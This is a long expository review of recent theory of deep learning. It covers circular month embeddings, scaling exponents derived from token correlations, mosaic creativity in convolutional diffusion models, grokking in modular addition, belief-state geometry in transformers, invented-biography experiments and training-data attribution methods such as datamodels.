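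Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found that for both months and years, M falls off roughly exponentially with separation. A wave with wavenumber k then has squared amplitude 2σ/(1 + σ²k²), where σ is the width of the fall-off, so slow waves have the largest amplitudes. The weaker fast waves produce the small ripples that other researchers had noticed in these curves. The formula also explains why linear methods can read a date off the embedding, since a few slow waves add up to a fair approximation of a straight line. With r waves, the squared error shrinks as 1/r for dates and as 1/√r for positions on a map.

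The predicted curves closely resemble those in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal activity of large language models. The evidence is weaker for American states, where the agreement is qualitative. The states don't lie on a regular grid, so Karkada and colleagues computed the waves numerically from the distances between state centres.

They also deleted from the table every count of one month occurring with another. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the right order (May was left out because it has other meanings). The information survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. In their model of this effect, the eigenvalue of a seasonal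 wave grows with the number of seasonal words, so altering the 144 month-to-month entries hardly changes it.

Someone who used a data-removal diagnostic to delete all the direct evidence about the order of the months would see little change, and might wrongly conclude that the order did not come from the corpus. Karkada and colleagues made this deletion in a table of counts for word embeddings, so a large language model might react differently. Their theory also gives each word one fixed position, whereas a language model adjusts the position to context. The theory does not explain how the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

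### Scaling laws and where their exponents come from

A neural scaling law describes how a model's loss falls as its data, its size or its computing budget grows. When data is the bottleneck, the law has the form

loss = L∞ + A × P^(−α),

where P is the number of training tokens and A is a constant. L∞ is the loss that remains however much data there is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent α says how much more data is worth. At α = 0.185, halving the reducible part of the loss takes about 42 times as much text, and at α = 0.141 it takes about 136 times as much. Developers fit such curves to small training runs and use them to plan large ones, but a fitted curve doesn't explain why α has the value it has.

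In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues review several rival explanations before giving their own. In kernel theories, α depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall and on how the target is spread over its modes. Other theories relate the error to the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. Michaud and others (2023) propose that a model learns separate skills, or "quanta", some of which it needs far more often than others. Suppose the kth most common skill occurs with frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), and the model masters a skill after seeing it a fixed number of times. After P examples, it has mastered roughly the P^(1/(1+a)) most common skills. The skills it still lacks account for a share of the text proportional to P^(−a/(1+a)), which is a power law.

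None of these theories has settled why the loss of language models follows a power law. Kernel theories assume fixed features, whereas language models learn theirs. Theorists have proved versions of the quanta account only for special problems, such as a simple kind of associative memory. In recent work, the loss also follows a power law when the data contain none, for instance when the training sequences are random walks on a graph. A power-law curve alone is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism. Predicting the exponent α from the data is a much harder test, and Cagnetta and colleagues say that no earlier theory had passed it for a modern language model trained on real text.

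Their derivation uses two measurements. One is how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. For every pair of vocabulary items, they compare how often the second follows the first at a distance of n tokens with how often it would do so by chance. They put the differences in a matrix, and its largest singular value measures the strength of the correlation. In real text it falls roughly as n^(−β). A corpus of P tokens gives only a noisy estimate of this matrix, with errors of about P^(−1/2), so a model can detect the correlation at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than P^(−1/2). This holds up to a horizon of

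n* ≈ P^(1/(2β)).

The other measurement is how much a longer context helps. With n preceding tokens, even a perfect predictor has some average loss, called the conditional entropy, and it falls towards L∞ roughly as n^(−γ). If the model can use context only up to n*, its reducible loss is about (n*)^(−γ). Substituting the horizon gives

α = γ/(2β).

The last step assumes that the model quickly learns to use any context within its horizon well, so that the loss depends mainly on the horizon's length. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks.

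They measured both exponents on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Corpus | γ | β | Predicted α |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

They then trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on different amounts of each corpus and estimated α from the resulting losses. The estimate depends on how many points of the curve they include. Its 95% confidence interval overlapped the predicted range with up to 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories, and with all 8 on WikiText. The theory predicts a departure at larger P because the horizon approaches the longest context the model can process.

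In a second, more demanding test, Cagnetta and colleagues measured the loss separately for each context length n, which gives quite different curves. The theory predicts that the curves will coincide when the amount of data is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ, and they largely did. For one architecture on TinyStories, however, the curves coincided best with β between 0.6 and 0.7. The formula would then put α between about 0.23 and 0.27, yet this model's overall loss was still compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They also checked the assumption about fast learning and found that, for contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss approached its floor faster than P^(−α), as the derivation requires.

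Their claim that the formula has no free parameters needs qualifying, because they estimate γ from the losses of trained networks. They can measure correlations by counting, but there are far too many possible contexts to measure entropies that way. The prediction of how loss falls with data therefore depends partly on how a well-trained model's loss falls with more context. Several architectures gave consistent values of γ, as did a method that only looks up matching word sequences, so γ seems to be a property of the text. A developer would still have to train a good model on a corpus before making a prediction about it.

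The experiments also reached a horizon of only a few tens of tokens, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens and read contexts of more than 100,000. In WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond. If the theory is right, the loss curve should bend once the horizon passes that point, but nobody has yet trained on enough text of this kind to check.

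### Pictures assembled from patches

Many image generators are diffusion models. Their developers add random noise to training images step by step until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse the process. Given a noisy image and its noise level, the network estimates the direction in which each pixel's value should change. To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the estimated directions.

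For a finite training set, the best possible estimate is exactly a weighted average of pulls towards all the training images, where each image's weight is the probability that the noisy picture started out as that image. As the picture moves towards one training image, that image's weight and pull increase until the picture becomes an exact copy of it. A network that met its training objective perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training data, so any originality must come from falling short of that objective.

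In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) ask what kind of shortfall produces new but sensible pictures. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image, so each output pixel depends only on a window around it (locality), and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount (equivariance). Kamb and Ganguli derive the best estimate a network can make under these constraints. A network constrained only by equivariance can generate only shifted copies of training images. Under locality alone, the estimate for each pixel comes from comparing its window with the same window in every training image, so distant parts of a picture can come from different images.

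With both constraints, each pixel compares its window with patches from every position in every training image. A patch gets a weight proportional to

exp(−‖window − c × patch‖² / 2v),

where v is the variance of the noise and c = √(1 − v) is the factor by which the noising process has dimmed the original. The pixel then moves towards the weighted average of the patches' central pixels. Once the noise is gone, every pixel equals the centre of the training patch that is closest to its window. The picture is a mosaic of pieces from different training images, and the number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with its size.

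Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The unconstrained formula can produce only these two. When restricted to windows of 3 × 3 pixels, the formula can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel matches the majority colour of the window centred on it. Stripes two pixels wide meet this condition, since six of the nine pixels in each window match the centre, but a lone black dot on white doesn't, because the other eight pixels in its window are white.

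To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network, a ResNet and a UNet, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CelebA (faces). They gave the formula and the network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures pixel by pixel. The median r², the share of variation the theory accounts for, was between 0.89 and 0.96 depending on the network and dataset. This test is unusually strict because the theory has to predict each picture, not only an average over many.

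The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Late in the process, the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so whether one part of the picture becomes a leg can't depend on how many legs there already are.

Most current image generators also use attention, which violates the assumption of locality by letting distant parts of a picture influence each other. On 100 pictures from a CIFAR-10 model with attention, the theory's median r² dropped to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that only memorises. The network often seemed to have turned the predicted mosaic into a coherent object on a smoother background. The theory does not explain how attention does this.

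### Is locality a property of the network or of the images?

Kamb and Ganguli measured the size of the window in the trained networks rather than deriving it, and then used these values in the formula. The window shrank as the noise disappeared. Their results for faces also complicate an explanation based on architecture. The UNet can use information from the whole image, and on CelebA its output matched the version of the theory in which each pixel has information about its position. On the other three datasets, the same kind of network behaved as if pixels away from the border had no such information. Eyes and mouths are in similar places in every CelebA picture, so the data seem to have determined whether the network used position.

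Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that locality comes from correlations between pixels in the data. Standard statistics shows how this could happen. The best linear denoiser splits an image into principal components, the main patterns of variation in the dataset, and keeps a fraction λ/(λ + v) of each. Here λ is the component's variance, and v is now the variance of noise added without dimming the image.

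If two neighbouring pixels have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, their two components are the sum, with λ = 1.9, and the difference, with λ = 0.1. At v = 1, the best estimate of the first pixel gives weight 0.37 to that pixel and 0.28 to its neighbour. At v = 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour's weight would be zero at any noise level. The estimate depends on nearby pixels that correlate with the target, and depends on them less as the noise falls, even though nothing in the calculation is convolutional. The shrinking windows that Kamb and Ganguli measured follow the same pattern.

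Changing the network or the data can help distinguish the two accounts. Lukoianov and colleagues found that an optimal linear denoiser, which has no built-in locality, shows locality much like that of deep networks. If convolution were the cause, this denoiser should use the whole image. The pattern of locality also changed drastically on specialised datasets and came to resemble the principal components of the data, whereas convolution should produce the same pattern on every dataset. They also built a formula from the correlations in the data, and it matched the estimates of a trained diffusion model better than earlier formulas designed by hand.

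These tests suggest that the pattern comes from the data, though the architecture still limits which pixels a network can use. Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet could not use anything outside a window of 17 × 17 pixels, whatever the images contained. The mosaic mechanism works under either explanation, since it requires only that each pixel depend on a limited part of the image. The dispute matters most for predicting what happens with a new dataset, because if the windows come from pixel correlations, they could be calculated before training any network.

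There is probably also a stage of denoising at which no local rule is good enough. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* shows that local denoisers can work early and late in the process but must fail during a short interval in between. The timing of that interval depends on properties of the data, and the paper locates it in experiments on MNIST. A designer could then use a network that sees the whole image during that interval and small local networks for the rest of the process.

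### The case for "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues see work of this kind as the beginning of a scientific theory of deep learning, which they propose to call learning mechanics. The 14 authors include Karkada, Kamb and Michaud, so some of the people making this case are citing their own theories as evidence. By mechanics they mean a theory of how forces move a system. In training, the gradients, which depend on the data, are the forces that move the parameters. The theory should make falsifiable, quantitative predictions about average behaviour and have stated limits on where it applies.

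Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence. Some simplified networks can be solved exactly, and limits such as infinite width make others tractable. Simple empirical laws, including scaling laws, describe whole training runs. Theorists can separate the effects of some hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training, from everything else. Finally, networks with different architectures often develop similar internal representations. Simon and colleagues compare this list with the methods of physics, which also relies on solvable cases and limits. The success of these methods in physics doesn't establish that neural networks will be as orderly as planets or gases.

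Simon and colleagues write that theory plays little part in everyday practice, and one objection to such theory is that it is too remote from large language models to be useful. Their best counterexample is a method for choosing hyperparameters. The best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one, and large models are too expensive to tune by trial and error. The theory of very wide networks shows how to rescale the learning rate and initial weights with width, so engineers can tune a small model and transfer the settings to a large one. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that supported the work, Simon said that developers widely used this method in the era of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

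The rescaling rule counters the charge of uselessness, but it does not help explain what a model learned from its data, because the rule is the same whatever the corpus contains. There is much less evidence from large models on that question. Representations of the months form the predicted circle in large language models, but Cagnetta and colleagues tested their exponents only on small models, and Kamb and Ganguli's formula becomes less accurate when a network has attention.

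Another objection is that a theory of gradients and averages will miss the behaviour people care about most, such as how a model reasons. Simon and colleagues accept that the work is divided, and they compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics. Simon told Imbue that it would be very difficult to explain thought from quantum physics alone, but impossible to explain why neurons fire without atomic physics. The circle of months is a good example of the two fields working together. Interpretability researchers discovered the shape, and theorists then derived it from word counts. This was an easy case, however, because the relevant statistic involves only pairs of words. None of the theories tested so far derives a behaviour such as refusing a request or giving a false answer, and the analogy with physics gives no reason to expect that one soon will.

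Some critics argue that the field lacks a theory of data, since the same network and learning rule produce very different models from different corpora. Simon and colleagues concede that data distributions have "defied simple characterization". The theories of text and images largely support the critics. Karkada and colleagues can derive a circle for the months because month counts happen to be symmetric. Cagnetta and colleagues need two exponents that they measure from text but do not explain, and explaining them would require an account of language itself.

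On the other hand, researchers knew to measure these statistics because of the theory of training. A corpus has countless regularities, and nobody could have known from the text alone that γ/(2β) would matter. The theories also differ in how far they can condense the data. Pair counts and exponents are short summaries of a huge corpus, whereas Kamb and Ganguli's formula uses every patch of every training image. Lukoianov and colleagues' use of pixel correlations suggests that a summary may be enough for part of the problem with images too.

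Predicting scaling exponents could provide the clearest evidence for the programme, but Simon and colleagues still list the prediction of scaling laws among ten open problems. Cagnetta and colleagues have shown that their predictions match measurements on two small corpora, but they estimated one of the two exponents used in the predictions from models already trained on those corpora. A convincing test would be to fix γ and β for a new and much larger corpus and publish the predicted α before training the models.

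## Small networks trained on data whose structure is known

To explain what a model learned from Wikipedia, theorists first have to measure the statistics of the text. If a prediction then fails, they can't be sure whether they misdescribed the training or the text. Experimenters can avoid this problem by generating the training data from a rule they choose. They then know the right answer for every possible input, including inputs they left out of training, and can compare what they find inside the network with the rule. They have done this with modular addition (sums that wrap around, as on a clock), sequences generated by a hidden random process, and biographies of invented people.

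### Modular addition and grokking

Addition modulo P keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by P. Modulo 5, for instance, 3 + 4 = 2, because 7 leaves a remainder of 2. There are only P² pairs of numbers to add, so an experimenter can list them all, train a network on some and test it on the rest.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. Each number entered the network as a list of zeros with a single 1 (a one-hot code), so nothing in the input showed that 7 comes after 6. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen sums climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. Power and others first reported this sudden late generalisation, called grokking, in 2022.

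When Nanda and colleagues took the trained network apart, they found that it added numbers by means of waves. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/P. The network converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for b. Adding the numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

does this with products and sums. A second identity of the same kind gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the scores are as follows.

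| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick out the right answer, but the margin can be tiny. Modulo 113, frequency 1 gives the correct answer a score of 1 and its two neighbours 0.998 each. Combining several frequencies gives a much wider margin, because their peaks coincide only at the correct answer. The transformer used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, these give the correct answer a total score of 5 and its two neighbours about −2 each.

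Periodic patterns in the weights could be leftovers of the kind Saphra warned about, so Nanda and colleagues altered the network's output to test whether it uses them. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Replacing the output scores with a fitted sum of five waves also lowered the loss. The network therefore relies on the five waves, and the rest of its output is mostly noise.

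They then tracked the same five frequencies throughout training. At each stage, they measured how well the network did with only those frequencies in its output, and how well it did on the training sums without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums and didn't use the frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss barely moved, but the network's answers increasingly depended on the frequencies. The test loss dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the network lost what it had memorised. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other group operations, attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution interfering with the output of the general one.

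Weight decay, a part of the learning rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step (here by 0.1%), pushed the networks to discard the memorised table, because the waves solve the task with smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never grokked. With enough training sums, training and test loss fell together, with no delay between them.

The training set was the same after 1,400 passes as after 14,000, and the network fitted it almost perfectly at both points. An explanation of the late generalisation therefore has to include the weight decay and the number of examples as well as their content. Leaving one sum out of training would presumably also affect the two solutions differently. The network can't memorise the answer to a sum it wasn't trained on, but it would probably still learn the waves without any single sum.

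Nanda and colleagues could define their progress measures only after they knew which frequencies the finished network used, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

### Which frequencies, and in what order

While reverse engineering shows what a network learned, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, derive why it learns waves and which waves it learns first. They study a simpler two-layer network whose nonlinear function is squaring. They train it on all the sums at once, so there are no unseen sums on which it could grok.

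The weights start very close to zero, so each neuron hardly affects the output and is called "dormant". Each dormant neuron turns towards the pattern that best matches the network's remaining error. The closeness of the match, called the neuron's utility, determines how fast it grows. The first neuron to reach an appreciable size becomes active, and the loss drops. The active neurons then settle into their best joint fit, which removes the newly learned pattern from the error, and the dormant neurons begin to align with the error that is left. The loss therefore falls in steps, with a plateau before each. For the deep linear network, the same procedure gives the familiar result that the strongest mode is learned first.

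For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues encode the number a as a fixed list of p numbers rotated by a places. Any such list is a sum of waves of different frequencies, each with a coefficient that measures its strength. They prove that a dormant neuron's utility is greatest when it aligns with the strongest wave, and that this maximum is proportional to the cube of that wave's coefficient. The network therefore learns the frequencies in decreasing order of strength. Other things being equal, halving a coefficient makes the minimum wait before the network learns that frequency eight times as long.

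In the test, p was 20 and x contained three waves, with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. The loss is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients not yet learned, which starts at 100 + 25 + 6.25. Learning the first frequency should remove 76% of the initial loss, the second 19% and the third 5%. Gradient descent followed the predicted curve closely. No one has yet proved in general that the step-by-step procedure matches gradient descent, and the framework covers only two-layer networks.

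The order in this experiment came from the encoding the experimenters chose. In a one-hot code, every wave has the same strength, so the theorem predicts no order among them. Nanda and colleagues used a one-hot code, so the theory can't explain why their transformer ended up with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Chance seems to determine which frequency an individual neuron learns. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analyse two-layer networks with one-hot inputs. Each neuron's random initial weights contain a bit of every frequency. A frequency grows fastest if it starts out large and its phases in the two layers already nearly fit together. As in the deep linear network, it grows faster as it gets larger, so a small lead at the start becomes near-total dominance. In a network with 512 neurons trained modulo 23, each neuron ended up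 with one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. The task determines that the features are waves, but searching the training sums would not reveal why a given neuron learned its particular frequency.

He et al. also found that the learned function differs slightly from the textbook one. Even an ideally balanced set of neurons with squaring activations produces false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the correct peak. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the false peaks are at 1 and 3. The network still outputs 2, because only the highest peak determines the answer.

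Their account of grokking broadly agrees with the earlier one but differs on when weight decay matters. Nanda and colleagues saw the total size of the weights fall while the general solution was forming, and concluded that weight decay was probably driving its formation. In He and colleagues' networks, the weights were still growing at the corresponding stage, and weight decay became the main driver later. These networks treat a + b and b + a alike, and they first memorised the sums that appeared in both orders in the training set. Accuracy on training sums that appeared in only one order fell to zero before the networks learned those as well.

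### Beliefs about a hidden state

Text usually has more than one possible next word, unlike a sum, which has one right answer, so a hidden Markov process is a closer model of text. It has an internal state that an observer can't see. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

One simple process repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or a 1 at random. An observer knows this rule but starts watching at an unknown moment, so each of the three states ("0 next", "1 next" and "random next") has probability 1/3. Suppose a 1 appears. It can't have come from "0 next", and it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as a random one. The process has then moved on one step, so the observer now gives "random next" a probability of 2/3 and "0 next" a probability of 1/3. If another 1 follows, it must be the random token, so the observer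 is certain that a 0 comes next.

In general, if b lists the observer's probabilities for the states and the matrix T holds the probabilities of emitting the observed token while moving from each state to each other one,

new b = bT / (sum of the entries of bT).

With three states, the belief b is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs produced by all possible sequences form a shape in this triangle, and anyone who knows the process can calculate that shape without training a network.

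Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that a transformer trained on the tokens alone would contain this shape. This is not obvious, because training only rewards predicting the next token, and different beliefs can give the same prediction. In the three-step process, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after the sequence 01, and also after 10. But if it is 0, the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. So a network that treated the two beliefs as the same would make avoidable mistakes one step later.

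For the main test, Shai and colleagues chose a process with three states and three tokens, for which the correct beliefs about the current state form a fractal of triangles within triangles. They trained a transformer on the process's output and recorded the residual stream, here a list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They also calculated the correct belief for every input sequence, and used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the 64 numbers that came closest to these beliefs. When plotted in the triangle, the sums closely resembled the predicted fractal.

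A regression with 64 inputs might produce an impressive picture from little underlying structure, so they added controls. The fractal was absent early in training and emerged gradually. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs, so that each input was paired with the wrong belief, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle.

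For the fractal process, distances between beliefs largely match distances between next-token predictions, so the network might have represented little more than its own predictions. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which gives better evidence. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ. It has 36 distinct beliefs, many with identical next-token predictions. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs well (R² = 0.95) and distances between predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The regression recovered the whole shape only from all the layers together. The theory allows for this, because the last layer needs only the information relevant to predicting the next token.

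Shai and colleagues showed that the beliefs can be read out of the network, but they didn't test whether the network computes them by the updating rule. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addresses this question. It predicts the activity in the intermediate layers, and interprets attention as moving information within the space of beliefs to build up the final shape. It also notes that the same geometry occurs in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, so the shape appears to come from the data more than from the architecture. The theory also doesn't require the beliefs to be readable by a linear formula. Someone has since built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit task without that property, so the linearity comes from what gradient descent happens to find.

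### Invented biographies

A language model that answers a question about Abraham Lincoln may have learned the fact from a biography, or it may have seen the same question with its answer. Nobody can rule out the second possibility when the model is trained on web text. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) ruled it out by using 100,000 invented people. Each person has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. A program generated a six-sentence biography for each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates.

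They pretrained a model from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested it on questions about the other half and counted only exact answers as correct. The pretraining data included every biography, and the fine-tuning data included examples of the question format, so in principle the model had all the information it needed to answer.

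| Pretraining data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography per person, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| The same six sentences in one random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded biographies, fixed order | 41% |
| Five differently worded biographies, random order | 96.6% |

The model had memorised the single biographies. Given the preceding text, it predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li tried a model with 682 million parameters, 1,350 exposures to each person, and different fine-tuning settings, but none of these solved the problem.

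To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to read the attributes from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on a single fixed biography per person, the classifiers could not read the employer until just before the text named it (accuracy was about 2%, roughly what guessing gives). The model had apparently learned that a person born on this date, in this city, with this degree, works at Meta. A question supplies only the name, so the model lacks the other details it needs to recall the employer. The birth date, the only attribute that came directly after the name, did better than the rest, at 33%. When the model had trained on five wordings of each biography in shuffled order, the classifiers could read all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography had mentioned any of them, which means the model had attached them to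 the name.

Moving the questions into pretraining also helped. A model pretrained on one biography of each person, together with questions about half of the people, correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. It first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to students who revise from past exam papers.

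These results are a problem for explaining a model's answers by finding the right document. A search of the corpus would find the biography with the correct employer, and the model can reproduce that biography, yet it can't answer a question about the employer. It fails because the corpus has no other wordings of the biography, and no score assigned to an existing document could reveal that. Answers about one person also depend on documents about others, since rewording only some people's biographies significantly improved answers about people whose biographies stayed the same.

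Later researchers have reused the design. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses an adapted version of the biographies because no fact in it can be inferred from another, so a correct answer must come from recall rather than reasoning.

### How far the results carry over to natural data

All of these experiments show that a network can learn more than is explicit in its training examples, and that what it adds can be specific enough to predict or reverse engineer. They can't show how common such clean solutions are. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025), which finds the same wave algorithm in a recurrent network, says that researchers choose tasks like modular addition because they already understand what a good solution looks like. Successes on such tasks are therefore a biased sample. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties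 in Grokked Transformers* (2024) examined other modular operations and found them harder to analyse, because not all of them have a known formula to compare the network with.

Small tasks may also produce tidier networks. A network needs only one mechanism for modular addition, and weight decay can remove everything else over thousands of passes through the same few examples. A language model has to fit countless regularities at once. If networks are biased toward simple patterns, nothing in a one-rule dataset counteracts that bias. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. If they are right, some findings from such cases won't hold for realistic networks.

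There is some evidence that these findings extend beyond small networks and controlled data. Kunin and colleagues cite two studies that found wave-like features in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic, although no one designed those models' training data around sums. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their experiment with much more realistic biographies written by a language model, and report that other researchers confirmed their findings on Llama-7B, an existing pretrained model.

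The claim about beliefs is the hardest to extend. Shai and colleagues tested processes with three to five states and two or three tokens. Any body of text can be treated as the output of a hidden Markov process if the process may have infinitely many states, so the theory nominally covers English. But nobody knows what those states are, so the correct beliefs can't be calculated and compared with a model's activity. The beliefs would also have far more dimensions than a residual stream can hold, and the theory doesn't yet predict which ones a model would keep.

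A developer can test the biography result on a real corpus without knowing how the corpus arose. They can reword some of the documents, leave comparable ones unchanged, train a network on the modified corpus and count the correct answers for each group.

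## Removing data and training again

Rewording documents and training again is one way to find out what a corpus taught a model. A more common experiment removes documents instead. The simplest version measures the leave-one-out effect of a single training example z. If m(D) is some measurement of a model trained on the dataset D, such as its loss on a query, then

leave-one-out effect of z = m(D) − m(D without z).

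In the earlier one-parameter network f(x) = θx, training on examples A and B together gives θ = 2.6, training on A alone gives 3, and training on B alone gives 1. If the measurement is the output for an input of 1, the leave-one-out effect is 2.6 − 1 = 1.6 for A and 2.6 − 3 = −0.4 for B.

The idea of removing data and fitting again is much older than deep learning. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace it to statisticians who wanted to find the outliers distorting a fitted line. With n data points, they could fit the line n times, leaving out a different point each time, but this took a lot of computation and they soon looked for faster methods. For a neural network, each of the n fits is a complete training run.

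Researchers still judge the shortcuts against retraining, because it directly tests what the model would have done without a document. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) write in *TRAK* that judging a method by whether its highest-ranked documents look relevant is subjective and often unreliable, although it takes less computation than retraining.

### Duplicates and noise

When several documents state the same fact, the leave-one-out effect of each can be zero. Suppose two documents state a fact, and a model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 if it was trained on at least one of them and 0.1 if it was trained on neither. Removing one document changes nothing, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.8. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that groups of related examples often have a total effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

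The other problem is that training runs on identical data produce different models, as Saphra's classifiers showed. Suppose a model's output on some query varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, and removing a certain document lowers the average by 0.1. An experimenter who compares one run with the document to one run without it will learn almost nothing about the document's effect. To measure the difference with a standard error of 0.05, they would need about 800 runs of each kind.

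In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose that attribution should account for this variation. On their view, a dataset determines a probability distribution over trained models, and each training run draws one model from it. Attribution should then predict how the whole distribution shifts when an example is removed. The change in the mean is only one measure of this shift. Suppose every run on the full data gives an output of 0, but without a certain example half the runs give −1 and half give +1. Removing the example leaves the mean unchanged but raises the variance from 0 to 1. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, is also 1.

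Mlodozeniec and colleagues found such a case in a small regression task with one input variable. Removing one training point shifted the mean output most, but a different point had the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing that second point shifted the mean only modestly but made the outputs vary much more from run to run. On the MNIST digits, they predicted which training images to remove to reduce the variance of a measurement, and the variance fell when they retrained without those images. A developer could use this method to make training more repeatable.

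Mlodozeniec and colleagues also use the idea to defend influence functions, which estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Earlier studies had found that these estimates correlated poorly with actual leave-one-out retraining. They reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", and that a method may predict the shift in the distribution well but still fail to predict the result of any single run. Their experiments support this for small networks, which they could train enough times to see the distribution. Predicting the shift in the distribution doesn't solve the problem of duplicates, however. If a second document states the same fact, removing the first may leave the entire distribution unchanged.

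A developer whose model has misbehaved wants to explain that particular model, not a distribution over models. *MAGIC* (2025) therefore predicts how one specific model would have behaved had its training data been different. Its predictions nearly matched the true losses when a random 1% of the examples were removed. If one run in twenty produces the misbehaviour, single-model attribution can identify the examples that this run depended on, but distributional attribution is needed to find out whether removing them would make the next run safer.

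### Datamodels

Removing half the training set at a time has a much larger effect than removing one example, and every run then carries some information about every example. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this for image classifiers. They chose a random half of the training images, trained a network on it, and recorded its margin on a query image: the score it gave the correct class minus the highest score it gave any other. After many repetitions with new random halves, they fitted a linear formula,

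predicted margin = θ₀ + the sum of θⱼ over all training images j in the subset.

The formula uses only the list of included images, not the images themselves. The weight θⱼ estimates how much including image j raises the margin. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes most of them to zero, on the assumption that most training images don't matter for a given query.

For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks this way. Each took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight of them needed about a week. They used the same networks to fit a separate formula for each of the 10,000 test images. Without the penalty, formulas fitted to all 300,000 networks predicted worse than formulas fitted to 10,000 with a well-chosen penalty.

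On new random halves, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, averaged over 100 networks to remove noise. A harder test was to remove between 10 and 1,280 specific images at a time, a kind of removal not used to fit the formulas. The predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of 0.96, and 0.90 on a second dataset, of satellite photographs.

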